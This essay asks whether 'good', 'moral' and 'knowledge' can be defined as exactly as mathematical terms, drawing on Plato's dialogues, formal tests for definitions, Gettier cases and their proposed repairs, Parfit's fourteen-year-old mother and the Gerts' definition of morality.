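# Can "Good", "Moral" and "Knowledge" Be Defined as Exactly as Mathematical Terms?

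## What a definition does in mathematics, and what philosophers ask of one

A definition states what a word means, or what makes a thing the kind of thing it is. Mathematicians define their terms exactly. Once they have defined "prime number", every whole number either is prime or is not, and a single exception disproves a general claim about primes. Philosophers have tried for some 2,400 years to define "good", "moral" and "knowledge" to the same standard, but critics have found exceptions to nearly every definition proposed. Philosophers still disagree about whether the fault lies with the definitions, the words or the standard.

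The demand goes back to Socrates. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, he meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father over the death of a hired workman. The workman had killed a slave, and the father tied him up and threw him into a ditch, where he died of hunger and cold. Euthyphro's relatives think it unholy (more usually translated "impious") for a son to bring such a case. Euthyphro disagrees and claims exact knowledge of these matters, so Socrates asks him what holiness is. Euthyphro answers that it is what he is doing now, prosecuting a wrongdoer, whoever the wrongdoer may be. Socrates replies that he did not ask for one or two of the many holy acts. He wants "the essential aspect, by which all holy acts are holy" (in Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation), so that he can use it to judge whether any act by anyone is holy.

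Plato has Socrates make the same complaint to Meno, a visitor from Thessaly. When Socrates asks what virtue is, Meno lists one virtue for a man, another for a woman, and others for children, the old and slaves. Socrates says he was looking for one virtue and has found a swarm. If he had asked what a bee is, it would not have helped to hear that there are many kinds of bee. Meno then proposes that virtue is the power to govern people. Socrates asks whether that is the virtue of a child or a slave. Meno agrees to add "justly", but justice is one of the virtues, so he is now using a part of virtue to define virtue. Philosophers writing about knowledge after 1963 repeated this sequence of proposal, exception, repair and new problem many times.

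Socrates also tells Euthyphro that people who disagree about which of two numbers is greater soon settle it by calculating, just as they settle size by measuring and weight by weighing. The disagreements that turn people into enemies, he says, are about right and wrong, or good and bad.

School mathematics defines even numbers this way: *n* is even if and only if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. The form of this definition would have satisfied Socrates, because it states what all even numbers share and anyone can apply it to a new case. Fourteen is even because it is 2 × 7, while 7 is not, because no whole number doubled gives 7. Zero is even because it is 2 × 0. Some pupils feel that zero is neither odd nor even, but teachers don't treat that feeling as evidence against the definition. A definition can also be exact without being easy to apply. Finding out whether a number of ten million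 digits is prime takes a great deal of computing, but nobody disputes what would make it prime.

### Conditions and counterexamples

"If and only if" joins two claims. The "only if" half makes being twice a whole number a *necessary* condition of being even, which means that every even number meets it. The "if" half makes it a *sufficient* condition, which means that any number that meets it is even. Divisibility by 4 is sufficient for being even but not necessary, since 6 is even but not divisible by 4. Sometimes several necessary conditions are sufficient only together. For example, a square must have four equal sides and four right angles, but neither is enough alone, since a rhombus can lack right angles and a rectangle can have unequal sides.

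Logicians call the collection of all the things a term applies to its *extension*. A counterexample is a case that a definition wrongly includes in the extension or wrongly leaves out. Keeble (2025), in *The Philosophical Method of Exception*, considers defining a sock as "an article of clothing worn on the foot", then notes that a stocking fits too. That definition is too wide because its conditions are not sufficient. Meno's definition of virtue as the ability to govern is too narrow because a good child governs nobody, so governing is not necessary for virtue.

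Keeble's definition of a sock follows Aristotle's method, which is to name the general kind and then what sets the thing apart from the rest of that kind. The stock example is "Man is a rational animal". This method is hard to apply to relations. Protin (2024), in *Modern Definition and Ancient Definition*, rebuilt Aristotle's theory in modern notation and found it hard to see what the general kind and the difference would be for "paternal grandfather". The definition is easy to write in if-and-only-if form: *x* is a paternal grandfather of *y* if and only if there is someone, *z*, such that *x* is the father of *z* and *z* is the father of *y*. Knowledge is also a relation, between a person and a claim, and philosophers write its definition in this mathematical form. The best-known version is justified true belief, or JTB: a person S knows that *p* if and only if *p* is true, S believes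 that *p*, and S is justified in believing that *p*.

### Giving a word a meaning and reporting one

A *stipulative* definition gives a term its meaning by decision, so it cannot misdescribe earlier usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of "raimex", stipulated to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. It is then certain that raimexes are rational, and no observation could show otherwise. The German logician Gottlob Frege thought that mathematics should admit only stipulative definitions. A century earlier, Immanuel Kant had contrasted mathematicians, who make the concepts they define, with philosophers, who must work with concepts they are given.

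A *descriptive* definition has to match a meaning that the word already has. Philosophers who define "know" are trying to give this kind of definition, so a mismatch with existing usage counts against their proposals. Their search for necessary and sufficient conditions that capture a concept people already use is called *conceptual analysis*.

This difference affects what a counterexample can refute. The number 2 refutes the claim that all primes are odd, but it does not affect the definition of "prime". A case of justified true belief that is not knowledge does refute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, because a descriptive definition is a general claim about a concept that already existed. Philosophers therefore test such definitions as mathematicians test conjectures, where one counterexample is enough to refute the claim.

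The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three grades of adequacy, according to how closely a definition matches the word it defines. A definition is *extensionally* adequate if it has no actual counterexamples and *intensionally* adequate if it has no possible ones. It is *sense*-adequate if it also gives the word the right sense. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate, since somebody else might have been first. "Water is H₂O" is intensionally adequate, on the view that nothing else could have been water. It is not sense-adequate, because people used the word "water" correctly before there was any chemistry.

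Philosophers who define "good" or "knowledge" usually want at least intensional adequacy, so an invented story can count against a definition as heavily as a real event. Cargile (1987), in *Definitions and Counter-examples*, starts from a doubt raised by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, that a concept may only need to apply clearly in every situation people expect to meet, not in every situation anyone could conceive. This question does not arise in arithmetic. On the usual view there are no merely possible whole numbers, so a definition of "even" that works for all the actual ones has no further cases to cover.

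An *explicative* definition is a mixed kind that keeps the central uses of an existing word and stipulates the rest. The logician Nuel Belnap (1993), in *On Rigorous Definitions*, describes it as a proposal for "a good thing to mean by" the word, a phrase he learned from Alan Ross Anderson. One of his examples defines knowledge as justified true belief, with the qualification "in the present technical sense". This qualification makes the definition much harder to refute, but less informative about what people ordinarily call knowledge.

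### Two tests of a good definition

Logicians have two formal tests for definitions of all these kinds. Belnap derives both from the idea that a definition should explain all of a word's meaning and do nothing else.

*Eliminability* is the test of whether a definition has explained all of the new term's meaning. For every sentence that contains the term, there must be an equivalent sentence without it. Suppes (1991), in *Definition II*, gives the example of subtraction, defined by *x* − *y* = *z* if and only if *x* = *y* + *z*. The sentence "if *y* is not 0, then *x* − *y* is not *x*" becomes "if *y* is not 0, then *x* is not *y* + *x*", which has no minus sign. Defining *R*(*x*) as *R*(*x*) fails the test because, although the definition is true, it gives no way to remove *R* from a sentence.

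*Conservativeness* is the test of whether the definition has done anything else. Adding it must not allow anyone to prove a sentence in the old vocabulary that they could not prove before, because a decision about how to use a sign should not produce new facts about numbers, or about the moon. Suppose someone introduces an operation * on whole numbers in this way:

*x* * *y* = *z* if and only if *x* is less than *z* and *y* is less than *z*.

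This definition uses only familiar terms on the right, but it leads to a contradiction. Both 1 and 2 are less than 3, so 1 * 2 = 3. They are also both less than 4, so 1 * 2 = 4. Therefore 3 = 4. That statement is false in ordinary arithmetic and doesn't contain the star, yet it follows from a convention about the star. The equals sign implies that 1 * 2 is one particular number, but infinitely many numbers meet the condition on the right. Logicians therefore require anyone who defines an operation to prove first that exactly one *z* meets the condition for each *x* and *y*. The condition "*z* is the smallest whole number greater than both" meets this requirement and gives 1 * 2 = 3.

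Suppes gives an example of a bad definition, in which the variable *y* appears only on the right-hand side: *R*(*x*) if and only if *x* + *y* = 0. Since 0 + 0 = 0, *R*(0) holds. By the definition, 0 + *y* = 0 then holds for every *y*, and so 0 + 1 = 0. Suppes and Belnap both trace the two tests to the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy this attribution is mistaken folklore.

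The requirement that a definition pick out exactly one thing also bears on Socrates' question about holiness. Belnap gives the example of Vulcan, which the astronomer Le Verrier introduced as the planet responsible for certain astronomical anomalies. The definition implied that such a planet existed, but there was none, and relativity later accounted for the anomalies. "The one aspect that all holy acts share" likewise implies that there is such an aspect, which Euthyphro grants without argument.

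Belnap also tests one of Euthyphro's definitions for eliminability. Euthyphro proposes that the holy is what all the gods love, and he agrees with Socrates that they love it because it is holy. Replacing the word with the definition turns this into the claim that the gods love holy acts because the gods love them, which is not what he agreed to. So even if the definition picked out exactly the holy acts, it would fail in sentences with "because". Belnap concludes that no definition permits elimination in every context (quotation is an obvious exception), and that anyone who offers one should name the contexts they have in mind. The problem hardly comes up in formal arithmetic, since the language has no word for "because".

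A definition can easily pass the two tests. "*x* is good if and only if *x* is green" passes both, provided that "good" is a new word. If the word is already in use, people hold opinions that they express with it, for instance that kindness is good. Adding the definition then implies that kindness is green, which nobody had accepted. A counterexample to a descriptive definition also works by combining the definition with something people already believe to reach a consequence they reject.

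### Several senses for each word

A person can know that Paris is in France, know how to swim, and know Maria. The justified true belief (JTB) definition covers only the first kind of knowledge, *knowing that*. A good swimmer who cannot state a single truth about swimming is therefore not a counterexample to it, and neither is a modern biographer who has learned thousands of facts about Napoleon but did not know him personally.

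"Good" can describe things that have a function and states of affairs that have none. A good knife is one that cuts well, so "good" can be defined here by function. This definition is morally neutral, since a good poison is one that kills. It doesn't cover a good state of affairs, such as one in which fewer children fall ill, because that has no function to perform. Much of the argument in moral philosophy is about good states of affairs and what makes one outcome better than another.

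"Moral" has two opposites, "non-moral" and "immoral". As the opposite of "non-moral", it classifies questions. Whether to lie to a dying patient is a moral question, but whether to take the bus or the train usually is not. As the opposite of "immoral", it expresses approval. Torturing someone for fun is a moral matter in the first sense and extremely immoral in the second. "Concerned with harm to others" might do as a rough definition of the first sense, but it is absurd as a definition of the second, because torture is concerned with harm to others. Anyone who confuses the two senses can refute almost any definition of "moral" without learning anything about it.

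### The question

Anyone can stipulate a meaning for "good", such as "pleasant". This definition breaks no rule of logic, and it makes the sentence "whatever is pleasant is good" certain, but only because the sentence now means that whatever is pleasant is pleasant. That doesn't help someone decide whether to devote their life to pleasure. To conclude that they should, they would have to go back to using "good" in its old, approving sense.

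Belnap illustrates this manoeuvre with a gang member called Wordsmith, who explains the new word "noid" to his friends by saying that all the guys across Divider Street are noids, and all noids are born losers. Unless the gang already believed it, Wordsmith has used a supposed definition to tell them that everyone across the street is a born loser. People do the same with "good" when they defend a definition of it as a stipulation if challenged, but otherwise treat it as a guide to life.

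The question is whether a definition of "good", "moral" or "knowledge" can be exact, settling every case in terms that are themselves clear, and still match the meaning people already give the word. A stipulated definition can be exact, and a dictionary entry can be faithful enough to teach a learner the word, but doing both at once is harder. Keeble suspects that this is too much to expect from human language, and asks why people who accept imprecise boundaries for "sock" and "jewelry" should not accept them for "knowledge".

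Philosophers have given four main answers. Some hold that an exact definition is still the right aim, and that past attempts have failed only because the work is hard. Others would leave the words undefined, as modern geometers leave "point" undefined, and state the laws that govern them. A third group treats definitions as rules of thumb, which hold unless something specific about a case defeats them. A fourth gives up on capturing the everyday concepts and replaces them with exact ones built for a stated purpose.

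## Knowledge: why each proposed definition has met a counterexample

The definition of knowledge as justified true belief (JTB) has a much shorter history than textbooks often suggest when they say that philosophers accepted it for centuries, until its refutation in 1963. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, examined nine English-language textbooks on the theory of knowledge, published from 1899 to 1959. Before the 1940s, the textbooks covered perception, induction and the sources of knowledge, but they rarely defined the word, let alone by necessary and sufficient conditions. Even Ledger Wood's *The Analysis of Knowledge* offered a list of types, such as memory and introspection.

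Many philosophers of that period thought that nobody could define knowledge as a kind of belief, because they took knowing and believing to be two different acts of the mind. According to the Oxford philosopher John Cook Wilson, a man who knows something "does not believe at all what he knows". These philosophers cited Plato in support. Historians began to argue only in the mid-1950s that Plato had accepted a definition of knowledge as true belief with an account in the *Theaetetus*.

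Bertrand Russell thought that knowing a truth involves believing it. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) he considered defining knowledge as true belief validly deduced from known premises, but he soon gave the idea up. He concluded that knowledge is "not a precise conception" and that a very precise definition of it would mislead.

### Malcolm's dry gorge

After the Second World War, philosophers in Britain and at Cornell University began to look for the conditions for knowledge that Russell had thought could not be found. In 1947 the British philosopher A. J. Ayer proposed that a person knows something when they have a true belief and good evidence for it. Norman Malcolm, who taught at Cornell, worked out a way to test such proposals. In 1942 he had argued that the ordinary use of an expression includes how people would use it in situations that may never arise, and in 1952 he applied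 this idea to knowledge.

Malcolm imagines friends planning a walk in a gorge that may be dry. One believes there will be water but has no particular reason to think so. When they arrive, they find a stream. Malcolm holds that we would say this friend thought so and was right, but not that he knew. Now suppose he had a reason: it rained three days ago, and water usually flows there for at least that long after rain. Then we would be inclined to say that he knew. Since only the reason has changed, Malcolm concludes that having a reason is necessary for knowledge.

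He then varies the truth of the belief. The friend says he knows there will be water, because he saw plenty that morning. If there is water, he knew. If the gorge turns out to be dry, he only believed it, although his evidence is the same. So knowledge can differ from belief only in being true, which is hard to explain if the two are different acts of the mind.

Malcolm also thought that a person who knows something must be confident of it, but A. D. Woozley of Oxford soon found an exception. A good student may feel very unsure of her exam answers, yet we say she knew them when we see that she got every one right. So by 1953 philosophers were already using imagined cases to refute each other's conditions for knowledge. Edmund Gettier trained in this setting, taking his doctorate at Cornell and naming Malcolm in his dissertation as the main influence on his development.

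### Gettier's job applicants

The definition of knowledge as justified true belief (JTB) includes justification to exclude lucky guesses, such as the one Malcolm's friend made without a reason. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argues that truth, belief and justification are not jointly sufficient for knowledge, though he does not dispute that each is necessary.

He makes two assumptions about justification. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, since good evidence sometimes misleads. The second is that if a person S is justified in believing *p*, deduces *q* from *p* and accepts *q* because of that deduction, then S is justified in believing *q*.

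Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore believes that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that *the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket*. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, but he is unaware of both facts.

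The second belief meets all three conditions. It is true, because Smith will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. Smith believes it, because he saw that it follows from his belief about Jones. He is justified in believing it, because the president's word and the count justified his belief about Jones, and the deduction passes that justification on. The belief about Jones is false, but by the first assumption a false belief can be justified. Yet Smith does not know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, because his own coins make the belief true and he has not counted them.

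Gettier's second case has the same structure. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones is actually driving a rented car, but by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona.

Turri's *In Gettier's wake* mentions earlier cases of this type by the Indian philosopher Sriharsha in the 1100s, and by Russell and Alexius Meinong. But after 1963 almost all epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) took such cases to refute JTB, although Brian Weatherson has since defended the definition. Experimenters have also tested how widely people share Gettier's judgement.

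Such cases are rare in ordinary life, but epistemologists do not usually accept this as a defence of JTB. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* argues that nobody can say which situations are ordinary, meaning those where justified true belief amounts to knowledge, without saying how they differ from Gettier cases. Epistemologists therefore looked for the missing condition.

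### Repairing the definition

**No false steps.** In both of Gettier's cases, Smith reasons from a false belief about Jones. Within months of Gettier's article, Michael Clark proposed that all of a person's grounds for a known belief must be true, and so must the grounds for those grounds. This condition excludes both cases.

Turri describes a counterexample to Clark's condition. A student named Linus tells Dr Lamb that he owns a Lamborghini, shows her the title and lets her drive the car. She concludes that at least one of her students owns a Lamborghini. Linus thinks he is lying, because he believes the car belongs to a cousin with the same name and birthday. But the cousin has just died and left it to him, so what he told her is true. Dr Lamb's premise and conclusion are both true, but she seems no closer to knowing than Smith was. A defender of the condition might answer that she also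 relies on the false assumption that Linus is honest.

The condition is also too strict. Bill wonders whether Monica will wear a scarlet dress. She comes in wearing an ultramarine one, which he mistakes for indigo, and he concludes that it isn't scarlet. He has reasoned from a false belief, but he surely knows that the dress isn't scarlet.

**A causal link.** Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, argued instead that Smith lacks knowledge because the fact that makes his belief true, Brown's being in Barcelona, had no part in causing the belief. If Smith had read a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, he might well have known. Goldman therefore required a causal connection between the fact and the belief. He applied this requirement only to empirical knowledge, and thought JTB adequate for nonempirical truths.

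Goldman illustrates the causal condition with a volcano. A traveller sees solidified lava and infers that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. If the lava came from the eruption, she knows that it happened. But someone might have cleared away all the lava, and a century later another man, who had never heard of the eruption, might have spread lava around to suggest one. The traveller would then have the same evidence and the same true belief, but she wouldn't know, because the eruption wouldn't have caused her belief. Goldman adds that a person who relies on inference must also be right about the main links in the causal chain. If a newspaper prints the opposite of what its reporter saw, and a reader overlooks the word "not", he ends up with a true belief that the fact helped cause, but he doesn't have knowledge.

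Goldman himself supplied the case that defeated this theory in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976). Henry is driving through the countryside and points out a barn to his son. The barn is real, but Henry doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. The barn causes his belief in the normal way, and he has not reasoned from anything false, but he would have believed the same about any of the fakes. Most epistemologists deny that he knows he is looking at a barn. Some of them don't consider this a Gettier case, because Henry has made no mistake about the barn in front of him, but if he doesn't know, it still counts against the causal condition.

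**A reliable process.** Goldman then turned to the process that produces a belief. On the simplest version of this view, S knows that *p* if and only if *p* is true, S believes it, and the belief comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. This is meant to exclude Henry, because telling barns from barn fronts by eye is unreliable in that district. It should also exclude Shep, who sees a dog disguised as a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden behind the dog.

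Whether the condition excludes them depends on how one describes the process. Henry's process is reliable if described as eyesight, but unreliable if described as spotting barns in this district. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman objected in 1998 that reliabilists, the supporters of this view, have no principled way to choose between such descriptions.

Turri adds a version of the sheep case in which the process looks reliable however one describes it. The disguised dog follows Shep around, shows itself only when a real sheep is nearby, and keeps him away from anything else that might pass for a sheep. So whenever Shep sees what looks like a sheep, there is a sheep nearby. Turri finds it hard to believe that Shep knows this if he wouldn't know it with an ordinary disguised dog. This judgement is less secure than Gettier's, because one could say that Shep learns about nearby sheep from the dog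 as people learn how much petrol they have from a gauge they don't understand.

**Tracking.** The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a belief amounts to knowledge when it follows the facts. He replaced justification with two conditions:

- if *p* were not true, S would not believe that *p*;
- if *p* were true (in slightly different circumstances as well as the actual ones), S would believe that *p*.

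The first condition excludes every case so far except the one about the dog that follows Shep. If Brown had been in Boston, Smith would still have believed that either Jones owned a Ford or Brown was in Barcelona. If the building had been a fake, Henry would still have taken it for a barn. But if there had been no sheep nearby, the special dog would have stayed out of sight, and Shep would not have believed that there was a sheep. So Shep meets the first condition, and in the story he also meets the second.

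The first condition has another odd result. Suppose that an accurate thermometer reads 21 degrees. If the temperature were different, the thermometer would show something else, so by Nozick's conditions you can know that it is 21 degrees. If it is 21 degrees, then the thermometer is not wrongly showing 21 in a room at 18. But if the thermometer were wrong in this way, you would still believe that it was right, so by the first condition you do not know that this error has not occurred. You can therefore know that it is 21 degrees without knowing an obvious consequence of it. Nozick accepted results like this, which gave him an answer to sceptics: you can know that you have hands without knowing that you are not dreaming. Most critics thought that this answer did not justify accepting such results.

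### Zagzebski's recipe

After thirty years of such repairs, Zagzebski's *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (1994) argued that their failure was no accident. Most of the proposals defined knowledge as true belief plus something else, which epistemologists often call *warrant* (W).

1. Suppose that W does not guarantee truth. Then there can be a false belief that has as much W as knowledge requires.
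2. The belief is false through bad luck. (If it were false for some reason that one could state in general terms, one could have included that in W.)
3. Now change a fact that has nothing to do with W, so that the belief comes out true.
4. The belief still has W, because nothing that W depends on has changed.
5. The belief is now true and has W, but only good luck made it true, so it is not knowledge.

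Therefore true belief plus W is not sufficient for knowledge. An ordinary counterexample refutes only one definition, but this argument, if it works, is more like an impossibility proof, since it covers every definition that allows a false belief to have W.

Her clearest example is medical. Dr Jones's patient has all the symptoms of virus X, no other known virus causes them, and a blood test finds a very high level of antibodies against X. This evidence is all true, and it makes the diagnosis of X extremely probable. The diagnosis is the false belief that has W. An unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the patient's unusual biochemistry has kept his antibodies high since an old infection with X.

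Next, Zagzebski changes one fact so that the patient has just caught virus X, too recently for it to have caused any symptoms or affected the blood test. Dr Jones's belief is now true, and her evidence is as good as before, but the infection has nothing to do with that evidence. She doesn't know that he has virus X.

Zagzebski chose this example to test another popular repair, which requires that a person's justification be *undefeated*, meaning that no further truth would destroy it. A weak form of this condition covers only evidence within the person's reach, and Dr Jones meets it. The strongest form covers all truths, and no false belief can meet it, because its falsehood would itself destroy the justification. But this form is too strict. Turri imagines that you truthfully tell your friend Sophia you have just got a permanent university post, but your dean has gone insane and is certain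 that you haven't. The truth about the dean's conviction would undermine Sophia's reasons for believing you, but she surely knows about your post.

The recipe does not apply to every repair. A fact that doesn't exist can't cause anything, so no false belief can meet Goldman's causal condition. A false belief can't meet Nozick's first condition either, since S holds it even though *p* is not true. Both conditions therefore give a W that already guarantees truth, and Dr Jones's lucky diagnosis meets neither. The cases of Henry and of Shep's special dog suggest that these definitions fail for other reasons. Church's *The Gettier Problem* gives another example against the bare requirement that the fact cause the belief. A museum visitor looks into a box and sees what seems to be a spring, but is really a mirror image of a spring elsewhere in the box. The real spring causes the visitor's true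 belief that there is a spring in the box, but the visitor doesn't know that there is one. So a definition needs more than a W that guarantees truth.

### Does changing the fact leave W alone?

Step 4 is the weakest point of Zagzebski's argument, because it assumes that one can always make the belief true without affecting W. *Infallibilism and Gettier's Legacy* (Howard-Snyder, Howard-Snyder and Feit, 2003) proposes a condition for which this assumption fails: S's belief has warrant only if it would not be *accidentally* true if it were true. A belief is accidentally true when what makes it true is not properly related to S's reasons for it or to the process that led S to it.

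A false belief can meet this condition. Suppose a zookeeper has poisoned the only zebra by mistake and painted a mule to replace it. Visitors falsely believe they are looking at a zebra. But if there had been a zebra in the enclosure, it would most likely have been there because the keeper hadn't poisoned it or had found another. The visitors would then have seen a zebra in the ordinary way, and their belief would not have been true by accident.

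Dr Jones's false diagnosis may meet the condition in the same way, if her patient would most likely have had an ordinary case of virus X if he had been infected. When Zagzebski adds the recent infection, the diagnosis becomes accidentally true and no longer meets the condition. Changing the fact has changed W, so step 4 fails.

Trenton Merricks had argued in 1995 that changes of this kind cannot affect warrant. Suppose that Smith has a warranted but false belief that Jones owns a Ford Escort. Now suppose that, with everything else the same, an aunt of Jones's had died in obscurity seconds earlier, thousands of miles away, and left him an Escort. Merricks argues that her death could not take away Smith's warrant, so Smith would have a warranted belief that is true by accident, which both sides think impossible. He concludes that Smith's false belief never had warrant, and that warrant entails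 truth.

Howard-Snyder and colleagues reply that distant facts can matter. The fake barns deprive Henry of knowledge even though they have no effect on his eyes or his reasons. The aunt's death matters because it makes Smith's belief accidentally true. They add that, to cover every case, Merricks would have to show that some such accident could have made any warranted false belief true, and they see no independent reason to think so. They claim only that Gettier cases don't rule out warranted false beliefs, not that such beliefs exist.

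Their reply shows that Zagzebski's argument doesn't hold for every possible W. It works when W consists of things like evidence and good eyesight, which stay the same when an unrelated fact changes, but not when W includes a condition about how the belief would come to be true. However, their condition doesn't explain what makes a fact "properly related" to someone's reasons, and most of the repairs were attempts to explain this.

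In *What is Knowledge?*, Zagzebski grants that the condition proposed by Howard-Snyder and colleagues keeps out Gettier cases, but objects that it is vague and ad hoc. She compares it to defining knowledge as justified true belief that is not a Gettier case, which no Gettier case could refute but which doesn't explain what knowledge is. Howard-Snyder and colleagues answer that they are offering a constraint on theories of warrant, not a definition. They have therefore removed an argument that no such definition is possible, but have not supplied a definition.

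Church doubts that the condition can do even this much. Almost every belief owes something to luck, so if the condition ruled out all luck, we would know very little. If it rules out only large amounts of luck, he thinks new Gettier cases will appear. In his example, an expert on orchids narrows 20,000 species down to two and correctly picks the first. But one rival had altered the flower to look like the second species, and another rival, mistaking it for the second, had altered it to look like the first. The expert is right largely because of his skill, but Church thinks the expert doesn't know which species it is.

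### Letting W guarantee truth

The remaining way to avoid Zagzebski's argument is to define W so that no false belief can have it, because the argument needs a false belief with W to start from. In 1994 Zagzebski noted that few philosophers accepted this view, known as *infallibilism*, but in *What is Knowledge?* she adopts a version of it. On this view the truth condition is redundant, because W already includes it.

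If W consists of evidence that must rule out every possibility of error, much of what we ordinarily call knowledge doesn't count. Zagzebski describes a woman called Mary, who can recognise her husband in his usual chair from fifteen feet away in dim light. She has done it many times and is almost always right, but his brother looks very like him, and from that distance she could mistake one for the other. By this standard, Mary does not know that her husband is in the chair, even on an ordinary evening when he is. Dr Jones wouldn't know that a patient had virus X, even if the virus had caused all the symptoms. Turri points out that our evidence about the material world, the past and the future never quite rules out error, so we would know almost nothing about any of them.

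Infallibilists can reply that the alternative also has problems. Suppose that knowledge requires only that one's evidence make a belief highly probable, say 0.9. It is hard to say why the threshold should be 0.9 rather than 0.89 or 0.95. Turri also shows that any such threshold causes a problem when people combine what they know. If two independent beliefs each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that both are true is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is below the threshold. Someone could then know each of two things without knowing that both are true, even though this follows trivially.

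W can also guarantee truth without requiring stronger evidence. Malcolm's friend had the same evidence whether or not the gorge was dry, but he knew only when there was water. Ernest Sosa and others have built definitions on a similar idea. In Sosa's version, a person knows something when they have a true belief *because* they believed competently. On this definition, Mary knows on ordinary evenings, since her eyesight explains why she is right, but not when she has mistaken the brother for her husband. Smith doesn't know about the ten coins, because his careful reasoning doesn't explain why his belief is true. Church argues that infallibilism threatens to lead to scepticism, but admits that definitions of this kind don't obviously do so.

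The difficulty lies in the word "because". Henry's good eyesight seems to explain why he is right about the barn, but most epistemologists deny that he knows it is a barn. An exact definition would have to specify how much of the explanation must come from a person's ability and how much may come from lucky surroundings. Turri, who has defended a related definition, says it is still undecided whether any definition of this kind succeeds.

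Other philosophers reject the search for W. Timothy Williamson leaves knowledge undefined. Stephen Hetherington holds that people in Gettier cases do know, but only barely, and that we mistake their coming close to error for a lack of knowledge. Crispin Sartwell argued in the early 1990s that knowledge is simply true belief, because knowledge is the goal of inquiry and that goal is true belief. On his view, justification matters only as a sign that a belief is true. His definition is simple and avoids every Gettier case, but it implies that Malcolm's friend, who had no reason to expect water in the gorge, knew that it would be there.

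## "Good" and "moral": definitions that fail by counterexample and by open question

Philosophers who define "wrong" or "moral" run into counterexamples, just as those who define "knowledge" do. Those who define "good" also face G. E. Moore's 1903 argument that no definition of the word can be correct, however many cases it gets right.

### The girl who could have waited

Suppose we define an act as wrong if and only if it harms someone, where harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The "if" half fails because a woman who wins a job leaves the runner-up worse off than he would have been without her, but she has done nothing wrong. Changing "harms" to "harms unjustly" repeats Meno's mistake of using justice to define virtue, since "unjustly" needs a definition as much as "wrong" does.

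The British philosopher Derek Parfit found a less obvious exception, to the "only if" half, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start in life, though the child's life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she could have given a child a better start, and most people think that she should have waited. But a child conceived years later would have come from a different egg and sperm, so her actual child would never have existed. Her decision therefore did not make that child worse off. If it harmed nobody else either, she seems to have acted wrongly without harming anyone.

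One could save the definition by saying that causing someone to be in a bad condition harms them, even if they would otherwise never have existed. On this view, the girl harms her child, but so does every parent whose child will one day be ill. One could also defend the definition by accepting that the girl does nothing wrong, as the philosopher David Boonin does, though most people disagree. Parfit concluded that we need a principle that does not mention harm to particular people. He proposed that, if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead.

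Whoever is right about the girl, her case is evidence against defining "wrong" as "harmful to someone". If the word meant that, it would be a contradiction to say that she harmed nobody but acted wrongly, just as it is to say "he is a bachelor and his wife is a doctor". Boonin thinks the claim about her is false, but he understands it well enough to argue against it.

### Whose code?

"Moral" is harder to test in this way, because people use the word for different things even when they are only contrasting it with "non-moral". *The Definition of Morality* (Bernard Gert and Joshua Gert, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) distinguishes two senses of "morality". In the *descriptive* sense, it is a code of conduct that a society, a group or a person actually accepts. In the *normative* sense, it is the code that all rational people would endorse under certain specified conditions, even if nobody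 has ever accepted it.

Anyone who defines "morality" has to choose first between the code a society accepts and the code all rational people would endorse, because the choice decides what counts as a counterexample. A society whose code puts loyalty first and lets members seriously harm innocent outsiders would refute the claim that every society's morality protects everyone alike. It would not refute the claim that all rational people would endorse a code that does, since that claim isn't about what any society accepts. Gert and Gert draw a comparison with the word "food". The things people regard as food have little in common, because people eat some things that are not nutritious and refuse others that are. One could still ask what it would be rational to regard as food.

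For the normative sense, they define morality as the informal public system that all rational persons would endorse under specified conditions. In a *public system*, everyone the rules apply to can know them and follow them without being irrational. The system is *informal* if no referee or procedure settles every dispute, as in a game of basketball among friends.

This definition is only as exact as the words "rational" and "specified conditions". Kant's view of rationality led him to include duties to oneself, such as developing one's talents. Others call an act irrational only if it risks harm to oneself without a compensating benefit for anyone, and on that view morality is mostly about harm to others. Gert and Gert accept that the more one fills in these terms, the closer one comes to a moral theory. So their definition can cover rival theories only by leaving open the points on which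 the rivals disagree. Sceptics can also accept the definition and deny that any code fits it, much as no planet fitted the definition of Vulcan.

### The marks of a moral rule

A definition of "moral" in its descriptive sense has to separate a group's moral rules from its laws, manners and religious practices. *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality* (Stich, 2019) recounts that the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare did much to start the search for such a definition with *The Language of Morals* (1952). The search lasted until about 1990 without producing agreement. The question also mattered outside philosophy. In 1957 John Ladd published a study of the Navajo that described their rules of conduct as largely egoistic, so whether they had a morality depended on what makes a rule moral.

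One popular proposal was that people treat their moral rules as *overriding*, meaning that a moral rule takes precedence over any other kind of rule it conflicts with. The psychologist Elliot Turiel reported studies that make this doubtful. Participants judged it more serious for a boy to wear a dress to school, which breaks a convention, than for someone to steal an eraser, which breaks a moral rule. Stich expects that most people would also think it worse to turn up naked at your grandmother's funeral than to steal an eraser.

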